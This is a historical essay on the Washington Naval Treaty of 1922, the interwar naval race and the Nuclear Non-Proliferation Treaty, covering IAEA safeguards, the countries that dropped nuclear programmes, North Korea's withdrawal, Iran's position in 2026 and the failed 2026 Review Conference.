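The demobilisations after 1945 and 1990 followed a victory or a collapse, but the competitors in the naval race of the early 1920s were still armed and suspicious of each other when they agreed to stop. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It shrank and capped their battleship fleets for almost fifteen years but did not limit the number of most other warships they could build.

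### The race after the First World War

Germany's defeat had removed one large navy, but the three largest that remained, all from the winning side, were now competing with each other, mainly in building capital ships. These were battleships and the faster battle-cruisers, which had similar guns but less armour. The American programme of 1916 included ten battleships and six battle-cruisers. By November 1921 the yards had finished only one of the sixteen, though some others were 60 to 80 per cent complete, according to The Spectator (1921). The government had already spent about $330 million on the fifteen unfinished ships.

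Japan was planning a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battle-cruisers. Its army and navy took 49 per cent of the 1921–22 budget, the navy alone nearly a third. These figures come from a Dutch embassy report transcribed by Warshipsresearch (2022). When the Japanese parliament passed its budget in March 1921, it attached a warning that public discipline was deteriorating because people found it harder to make a living, according to the Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921).

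Britain still had the biggest fleet, but it had huge war debts. It had authorised four new capital ships but had not started building them (Dickinson College, 2020).

All three governments therefore wanted to save money. Takahashi Korekiyo, who became Japan's prime minister that November, hoped to cut the military budget, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. His navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw a military benefit in accepting limits, since the Americans would have to reduce their fleet too, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains.

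But none of the three countries wanted to stop building alone. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 with a speech printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He argued that if the ships under construction went ahead, rivals would build more to match them, and that no single navy could be expected to make the sacrifice. He then proposed that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships totalling 1,878,043 tons, a plan that the Associated Press's *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) called more drastic than the keenest supporter of disarmament had dared to hope.

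### What the Washington treaty limited

The treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gave each navy a maximum total tonnage.

| | Capital ships, tons | Ratio | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
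| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The fleets would reach these sizes as new ships replaced old ones. At first Britain kept 22 capital ships of 580,450 tons, the United States 18 of 500,650 tons and Japan 10 of 301,320 tons.

With a few exceptions, the navies could not start building new capital ships until ten years after Hughes's speech. After that, they could replace ships that were twenty years old, but a new ship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Without these limits on individual ships, the navies could have kept competing by replacing old ships with much more powerful ones.

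France and Italy could start new capital ships in 1927 and 1929. The exceptions for the three larger navies arose because Japan refused to scrap its new battleship *Mutsu*, which public donations had helped to pay for. In return, the United States could finish two ships that were over 90 per cent complete, and Britain could build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018). All three countries scrapped more of their older ships to compensate.

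The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or on Guam, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan could not fortify Formosa or several other island groups. Hawaii was exempt, and so was Singapore, which lay just west of the zone where the restrictions applied to Britain.

Navies had six months from the treaty's entry into force in August 1923 to make the surplus ships unfit for war, for example by removing their guns and ammunition. They had another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. The United States disposed of thirty ships worth about $300 million, eleven of them unfinished, according to Walsh's *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (1944).

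Each country could also turn two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers. This was attractive because, as the U.S. Navy points out, the navies had used up most of their battleship allowance but little of their carrier allowance. The United States converted two battle-cruisers into the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan also used condemned hulls for the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, whose aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

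### How the navies checked on each other

The treaty did not provide for inspections. A government replacing a capital ship only had to tell the others when it had authorised the new ship, when work began and finished, and the ship's weight and main dimensions. This was enough because a battleship took about three years to build on an open slipway in a busy port, usually after a public debate about its funding. A rival that spotted an illegal ship would have had years to respond.

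Ships were easier to count than to weigh. The treaty defined a ship's weight as its weight when fully manned, armed and supplied but without fuel, which foreigners could not check from the quayside. Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed.

Governments could also hide ships with enough effort. After the treaty expired, Japan built the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* behind screens. The Americans knew that Japan was building large battleships but did not know that they exceeded 60,000 tons.

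### Shipyards after the treaty

American naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1923, although some of the drop came from winding down after the war. The Japanese navy's budget fell from 499 million yen to 394 million in 1922–23. Japanese officials had begun cutting their estimates in November 1921, three months before the treaty was signed. But Japan kept building ships while the government waited for news from Washington, which suggests that both the agreement and the shortage of money contributed to the cuts.

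The treaty made no provision for the shipyards or their workers. Orders for merchant ships had also slumped, so the yards could not easily replace the lost naval work. William Cramp & Sons, a major Philadelphia warship builder, closed in 1927. The Newport News yard in Virginia converted more successfully and made turbines for hydroelectric dams.

A heavy investment in a Newfoundland paper mill nearly ruined the British arms maker Armstrong Whitworth. In 1927 the company had to merge its arms and naval shipbuilding business with that of its rival Vickers. Like the American mergers of the 1990s, this left the surviving capacity with fewer owners.

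### The move to cruisers

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard and shifted their building to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Between the conference and January 1929, Japan laid down or approved 125 naval vessels, France 119, Italy 82, Britain 74 and the United States 11, according to figures Walsh quotes from the *Congressional Record*.

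David Walsh, who chaired the Senate's naval committee in 1944, used these figures to argue that the treaty had made the United States complacent. The figures exaggerate the difference, because a small submarine counts as much as a cruiser and the United States had a surplus of destroyers left from the First World War. But they leave little doubt that the other powers kept building.

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to extend the Washington ratios to these ships. Britain wanted about seventy cruisers to protect its trade routes and suggested making most of them smaller, with 6-inch guns. The Americans had fewer overseas bases and preferred large cruisers that could travel further. Even with smaller ships, Britain needed a total at least twice what the Americans had proposed, according to Naval Gazing (2019). Japan wanted to raise its ratio from 60 to 70 per cent,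 the minimum its planners thought they needed to win a battle in home waters. The conference broke up after six weeks without agreement.

### William Shearer and the shipbuilders

Three American shipbuilders stood to gain from the failure. A few months before the conference, the US Navy had ordered cruisers worth $53.7 million from Bethlehem, Newport News and New York Shipbuilding, and a successful conference would have cut these orders substantially. The companies later reported profits of 25 to 37 per cent on cruisers from the 1927 programme, according to the U.S. Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936).

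The shipbuilders secretly paid William Shearer, a naval propagandist, to go to Geneva. Time's *Lobbyist Shearer* says he spent six weeks there using statistics on cruisers to keep the British and Americans from agreeing. The affair became a scandal in 1929, when he sued the companies for $257,655 in back pay, as Time's *Arson* reported, and the Senate opened an inquiry. The president of New York Shipbuilding testified that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all, according to the Australian Press Association's *Big Navies*. Bethlehem's leaders said that, as far as they could recall, they had not heard of him until December 1927.

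Shearer also seems to have had help from the US Navy. He testified that an admiral had urged him to go to Geneva and that he had received secret naval information. According to the Nye Committee (1936), the Senate committee that investigated the arms industry, the navy did not deny that he had confidential documents in Geneva.

After the conference he took credit for its failure, but in 1929 he told the senators that he did not claim to have broken it up, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*. He had reason to exaggerate his influence to the companies that owed him money and to play it down before the Senate.

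Historians have explanations for the failure at Geneva that do not depend on him. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* gives the immediate cause as the American failure to win concessions from Britain on cruisers. Lisio (2014), in *War at the Peace Table*, emphasises the role of the British Admiralty, especially its former head, David Beatty. The Spectator (1929) observed that the two governments were still having essentially the same argument two years after Geneva. The shipbuilders paid for an attempt to wreck the conference, but the cruiser dispute alone would probably have been enough to wreck it.

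Shearer later lobbied in Washington, where he handed out anti-British pamphlets in 1928 as the House of Representatives passed a bill for fifteen more cruisers, which became law in 1929. The Nye Committee also found signs that the navy used the shipbuilders to lobby for its own interests, so influence ran in both directions.

### From London to rearmament

After Geneva, the governments decided that politicians should lead the next negotiations and naval experts should only advise. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 extended the halt in capital-ship building to the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. Competition in these classes had gone on for eight years before the three largest navies agreed to limit them.

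Japan got close to 70 per cent of the American total in these smaller ships but only 60 per cent in the largest cruisers. Many Japanese naval officers were furious. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through, and he died the next year. Opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the navy, and by 1934 Japan was demanding equality with Britain and the United States.

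Under the Washington treaty, any member could end the agreement for everyone from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. It did not have to give a reason, a point that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers in discussing how an AI treaty might end. Japan gave notice in December 1934. It walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936, and the *Los Angeles Times* responded, "So now for a naval race!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Both treaties' limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of 1936.

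American rebuilding had begun while the limits were still in force, partly to create jobs. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt took $238 million from an unemployment relief fund to pay for 32 naval vessels. Trade unions had supported the spending, but when the expected jobs did not appear, some accused the navy of a "double cross", according to the Senate's munitions report. A 1934 law turned the treaty limits into a target by authorising construction up to them. Congress first voted to exceed the limits in May 1938, six months after Japan began building the *Yamato*.

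### Whether the treaties restrained the race or diverted it

The case for the treaties is strongest for battleships. Between February 1922 and the end of 1936, the three largest navies started building only two battleships, both British and expressly allowed by the Washington treaty. The naval historian John Jordan argues that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all its members fairly well, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025). On this view, it is unreasonable to blame an agreement about warships for failing to prevent the Second World War.

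Only part of the competition moved to other types of ship. American naval spending did not return to its 1921 level until the end of the 1930s. A cruiser was also much cheaper than a battleship, so even an intense race to build cruisers could cost less than the battleship race it replaced.

The more serious criticism is that the treaty helped Japan, the signatory most likely to overturn the settlement. The freeze on Pacific bases made Japan the dominant military power in the region, according to Weapons and Warfare. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would have had to cross the Pacific without a strong base beyond Hawaii. In Jervis's terms, this eased the security dilemma, because each navy was strong near home and weak near its rival. But it also gave Japan less to fear from the United States when it seized Manchuria in 1931.

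Much of the American weakness was a choice, though. The treaty allowed more carriers and any number of cruisers, but Congress did not pay for them. In February 1939, more than two years after the restrictions on Guam had expired, the House of Representatives voted 205 to 168 against spending $5 million on Guam's harbour. Walsh would answer that the treaties had encouraged this complacency, and it is hard to separate their influence from the public's unwillingness to pay for a larger navy.

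Japanese opponents of the treaty saw the 60 per cent ratio as a humiliation, but Katō understood that it also restrained the much richer United States. In July 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, more than the entire Japanese navy.

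## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is mostly about weapons that its members do not have, unlike the naval treaties, which limited ships that their members already had. Five NPT members may keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate giving them up, and the rest have promised never to get any.

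In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine countries have it today. Supporters of the treaty give it much of the credit for the low number, but many governments had other reasons to do without nuclear weapons, and some closed their programmes before they joined.

### The Baruch Plan

The first American proposal for controlling nuclear weapons was far more ambitious than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The officials and scientists who had worked out the idea doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear plants, because a government could divert material from a plant that appeared to be civilian. Under the proposal, only the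 authority could run such plants, so a government would commit a violation simply by running one, and inspectors would not have to prove that it had diverted material.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only when international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and set up controls later. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, which would have taken away the Soviet Union's main protection in the Security Council. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

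*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the failure, including the hostility of the early Cold War, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work it covers, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American nuclear dominance permanent. These researchers think the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else.

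The terms of the Baruch Plan and the NPT fit that account. The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to forgo building any. The NPT did not require either country to give up anything by a particular date.

### The bargain of 1968

Ireland and other states had been calling for a treaty since the 1950s, but the superpowers took longer to work out what widespread proliferation would mean for them, according to Gibbons (2021). In 1961 the UN General Assembly passed an Irish resolution that asked countries with nuclear weapons not to pass them on and other countries not to acquire them. These two obligations became the treaty's first two articles, as New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* recounts. The main provisions are:

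- **Article I.** The nuclear-weapon states must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them.
- **Article II.** All other members must not receive, make or seek help in making them.
- **Article III.** Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check that civilian nuclear material is not going into weapons.
- **Article IV.** Every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members should help each other to develop it.
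- **Article VI.** Every member must negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.
- **Article X.** A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet this definition. No other country can join the group later, even if it builds nuclear weapons.

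Article IV makes the treaty harder to police. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a member can come close to having a weapon without breaking any rule. But the article was also the main reward for countries without the bomb, so the superpowers probably could not have left it out.

Article VI is weak because it requires only negotiations and sets no deadline. Several governments without nuclear weapons had asked for specific commitments, such as a ban on nuclear tests, but the superpowers refused. According to *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a study of speeches at the treaty's conferences, drafters included disarmament because few people then expected other countries to do without the bomb indefinitely while five kept it.

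The treaty's original term was twenty-five years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so they could no longer make a further extension depend on progress towards disarmament.

### How inspectors look for missing material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the safeguards. Governments founded it in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check how countries used that technology. Some proposals for controlling AI take the agency as a model.

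A new member declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its nuclear plants. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, which inspectors check by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and sending samples to a laboratory. Inspectors can also use detectors to estimate uranium's enrichment from the gamma rays it gives off. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record any movements that nobody reported.

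The basic calculation is the same as for cash in a till:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89, one kilogram is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong, or somebody may have taken it.

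The agency judges such a gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets a time limit within which inspectors should be able to detect a loss of that size. The limit is shorter for material that a country could quickly turn into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to detect a loss |
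|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Some physicists consider these quantities too high, because an experienced designer could make a bomb with less. Measurement error at very large plants is a more practical difficulty. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its figures could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without anybody cheating. At such plants the agency has to rely more on cameras, seals and inspectors who are always on site.

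These methods check declared material at declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to ones they had been visiting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which more than 140 countries have brought into force. A country that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

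The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide something can decline it. But even the ordinary safeguards greatly ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector can weigh uranium without learning much about the rest of a country's defences. It also helps that bomb material comes from a small number of specialised plants, which is why Vaynman and Volpe place nuclear technology among those whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart but which are not deeply integrated into the economy.

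### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, sets out the optimists' case. They argue that only one country has left the treaty and that none has built a bomb while under its safeguards. They add that governments learn more from inspections about what their neighbours are doing, which makes cheating riskier.

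A simple comparison of members with non-members proves very little, though. Suppose 90 out of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and all join, while the 10 that want it stay out. Membership would then predict restraint perfectly, even if the treaty had never changed a country's decision.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get round this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that they treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely the country was to ratify the treaty, given its other characteristics. They then paired very similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

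The matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. A government that secretly wants the bomb has every reason to hide it, so two matched countries could have quite different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result, but smaller ones could still mean that the true effect is well below sixfold.

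The data are also limited because few countries have built nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change a finding. Of the thirteen statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu tabulated, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's own analysis the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

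A government may also join the treaty sincerely, only for a later government to want a bomb. The later government might find that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans to countries able to stop it. The treaty would then matter even though signing it required no sacrifice. Kaplow (2015) offers some support for this idea, finding that the nonproliferation agreements a country had joined significantly affected how likely other governments were to make sacrifices to act against it if it sought the bomb.

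### Allies, sanctions and open economies

The other explanations for restraint do not all compete with the treaty, and some of them help to explain how it works.

American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb of their own. It also gave the United States leverage, because it could threaten to withdraw that protection. Two of the governments it pressed, South Korea and Taiwan, had already ratified the NPT. In the mid-1970s the United States pushed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium, and in 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a scientist there told the CIA about the weapons programme.

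Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that counting only the countries that suffered economic sanctions, such as Pakistan and North Korea, understates how well sanctions work. After Congress passed laws in the 1970s to cut off aid to countries that imported sensitive nuclear technology, governments that depended on the United States mostly stopped before sanctions were necessary. Sanctions therefore fell on the governments that went ahead, which were the least likely to give way.

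In an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman interpret the NPT as a deal between the superpowers to keep the bomb from everyone else, with each pressing its own allies and clients. This would explain why two rivals drafted the treaty together. It also implies that the treaty depends on their continuing to cooperate.

Etel Solingen's explanation is the most relevant to a war economy. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007) she compares East Asia with the Middle East and finds that leaders whose supporters depend on trade and foreign investment have usually avoided nuclear weapons, because a weapons programme would frighten investors and invite sanctions. Leaders who rely on protected industries, state enterprises and the armed forces have less to lose and can use the bomb to win nationalist support. This is only a tendency, since India began opening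 its economy in 1991 and still tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The order of events in some well-known cases gives another rough test.

| Country | Joined the NPT | Gave up its programme | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1970 | 1960s | High cost, doubts about military value |
| South Korea | 1975 | Late 1970s | American pressure |
| Taiwan | 1970 | 1988 | American pressure |
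| South Africa | 1991 | 1989–91 | End of regional war and of apartheid |
| Argentina | 1995 | Around 1990 | Democracy, better relations with Brazil |
| Brazil | 1998 | Around 1990 | Democracy, better relations with Argentina |
| Iraq | 1969 | 1991 | Defeat in war, intrusive inspections |
| Libya | 1975 | 2003 | Sanctions, secret talks with Britain and the United States |

Sweden, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear weapons programmes before joining the treaty, while South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Libya joined and continued weapons work until they came under outside pressure. On this evidence, the treaty rarely led a determined government to stop. But these cases leave out the countries that never started a programme, where the treaty would have had most of its effect if it reassured governments about their neighbours.

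In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite counted close to twenty countries that had given up nuclear weapons programmes, which would make reversal about twice as common as getting the bomb and keeping it. His generous definition includes governments that stopped working on a weapon but deliberately kept the skills and plants to start again, which he calls "hedging". Rupal Mehta, in *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), emphasises what outsiders did and argues that the United States got the best results by offering rewards while keeping the threat of force in the background.

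### South Africa's bombs and its arms industry

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. By 1989 it had six bombs and parts of a seventh. Its white minority government had started the programme in the 1970s, when it was fighting in Namibia and Angola, feared the Soviet Union and the Cuban troops in Angola, and had no ally that would protect it.

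Most of these reasons no longer applied by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. South Africa, Angola and Cuba had agreed on a Cuban withdrawal, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, which the bomb made harder. Some historians suspect that his government also did not want a future African National Congress government to inherit nuclear weapons. Because all these motives favoured disarmament, it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

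The treaty contributed little to South Africa's decision to disarm, but it helped the country prove that it had done so. Technicians had taken the bombs apart before South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk did not publicly admit until March 1993 that they had existed. IAEA inspectors then went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, estimated how much uranium it could have produced and compared this with South Africa's declared stock. They found no sign that any was missing.

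South Africa kept the uranium under safeguards and used some of it in a research reactor to make isotopes for hospitals. The country became one of the world's largest producers of these isotopes, an unusually clear example of conversion to civilian use. As with the factories of 1945, there were civilian customers for something the reactor could already make.

But the nuclear programme was a small part of South Africa's arms industry. After the UN imposed an arms embargo in 1977, the state company Armscor organised production of everything from rifles to armoured vehicles, and by the late 1980s the industry employed about 130,000 people. More than half of these jobs disappeared over the next decade as military spending fell. In 1992 the government moved Armscor's factories into a new state company, Denel, which had to look for customers abroad.

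Nelson Mandela's government, elected in 1994, continued to support arms exports. In 1999 its successor signed contracts for European warships, submarines and fighter aircraft, partly because the suppliers promised to invest in South African industry. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons altogether, while its conventional arms industry, which the NPT did not restrict, shrank but survived.

Some of the nuclear expertise also went abroad. In 2004 South African police found parts of an enrichment plant meant for Libya in a factory near Johannesburg. Two of the engineers they charged had supplied South Africa's own programme.

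### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil had no bombs to dismantle, and historians still disagree about whether either had decided to build one. But both had military governments that refused to join the NPT and secretly developed ways to enrich uranium. Brazil's armed forces ran a parallel nuclear programme, and the air force dug a deep shaft in the Amazon that looked suited to a nuclear test. Neither country could be sure what the other intended, which is the kind of security dilemma Jervis describes.

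Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved before either country gave up any part of its nuclear programme. The two governments settled a dispute over dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. After both countries returned to civilian rule, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney began visiting each other's nuclear plants, including enrichment plants that the military had kept secret. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a suspected nuclear test shaft in Brazil.

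In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for nuclear material in both countries. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A further agreement brought in the IAEA, which has to reach its own conclusions but can share equipment and inspections with ABACC. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Solingen's theory fits this case well, since both governments were opening their economies and wanted foreign investment and technology. The theory that fear of a rival drives proliferation fits less well, because the two countries had not fought each other since the early 1850s. Brazil's programme seems to have owed at least as much to the armed forces' ambitions and to resentment of a treaty that gave the country second-class status as to fear of a rival.

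Brazil kept some of its nuclear technology secret even under mutual inspection. In 2004 it hid its new centrifuges from IAEA inspectors behind screens, saying that it had to protect commercial technology. After months of negotiation, the agency accepted a partial view and checked the material going in and coming out. Although Brazil abandoned the weapons option, it still enriches uranium and plans to build a nuclear-powered submarine.

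### The countries that built the bomb anyway

For its first two decades, the treaty did not include many of the countries that mattered most. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares it in those years to a picket fence. France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all had active weapons programmes, also stayed out for some or all of those two decades.

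India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not break it when they built nuclear weapons. India exploded its first device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries reacted by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such exports. In 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which gave a country outside the treaty access to much of the civilian trade that Article IV offers to members.

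North Korea is a worse failure for the treaty than the states that never joined, because it was a member. It joined in 1985 and told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's chemical analysis showed it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

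The agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty and needed to give only one more day's notice, since it had served the rest in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The treaty's other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* counts North Korea as the only country to have developed the bomb in violation of the treaty. The safeguards worked in 1992, when inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months. But nobody was willing to go to war over it, and Article X let a country that had benefited from membership withdraw and keep its nuclear plants. North Korea is a clear case of breakout that better measurement would not have prevented.

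### Iran's position in late 2026

Iran is still a member of the treaty, but its case is a test of what happens when other countries bomb a member's safeguarded plants. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. These dates come from an agency report published by Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

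The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be working, but may not have destroyed the uranium. Before June 2025 the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, although it would need further enrichment for use in a typical bomb.

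Nobody outside Iran has been able to check where it is. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In its November report, the agency warned that it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material, which is different from having evidence of one.

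The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say there is no technical reason why inspectors cannot return. Iran may well have a military reason to keep them out. A second war began in February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again, and an accurate inspection report on the uranium could also show an attacker where to strike. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in Iraq in the 1990s.

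Some Iranian politicians now want to leave the treaty. Members of parliament have drafted withdrawal bills, and Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security commission, said they could pass one quickly once the state decided to withdraw, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. On 23 November the foreign ministry said Iran had not made that decision, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). A senior security official had said earlier that Iran might leave if the attacks resumed.

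The former Iranian diplomat Mousavian, in *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, argues against leaving the treaty. He accepts that Iran has faced double standards, but thinks that rushing to build a bomb would provoke another attack before Iran had a weapon that could deter one. This reason for remaining a member is purely strategic, and it would be less convincing if Iran expected to be attacked whatever it did.

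### The 2026 Review Conference

The members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

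This time the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it, but Iran refused to accept it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the document forward. Russia, China and Iran then opposed a more modest agreement on improving the review process, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes.

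The document would not have changed much anyway. Over the month it shrank from thirteen pages to eight, and Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to take out specific commitments on disarmament. The losses, which United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists, included:

- criticism of countries that were modernising or expanding their arsenals;
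- a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which had expired;
- a halt to the production of bomb material;
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely;
- human control over nuclear weapons.

The five nuclear-weapon states could still cooperate to protect their own arsenals while they argued about Iran, Ukraine and each other's forces. They were less united on stopping proliferation, and supporters of the treaty consider such unity one reason for the treaty's past success. The United States wanted to remove a passage urging the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the ban on nuclear tests, but most other members managed to keep the passage in.

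The treaty remains legally in force whatever happens at these conferences, and the next one will be in 2031. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that members still support it strongly in their speeches but do much less to carry it out. Iran is not the only cause for concern. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it. The Loop's *Nuclear future* warns that the invasion could push more countries towards nuclear weapons. Governments that fear foreign intervention can draw a similar lesson from Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi was overthrown and killed following a NATO air campaign eight years after he agreed to give up the country's nuclear weapons programme.

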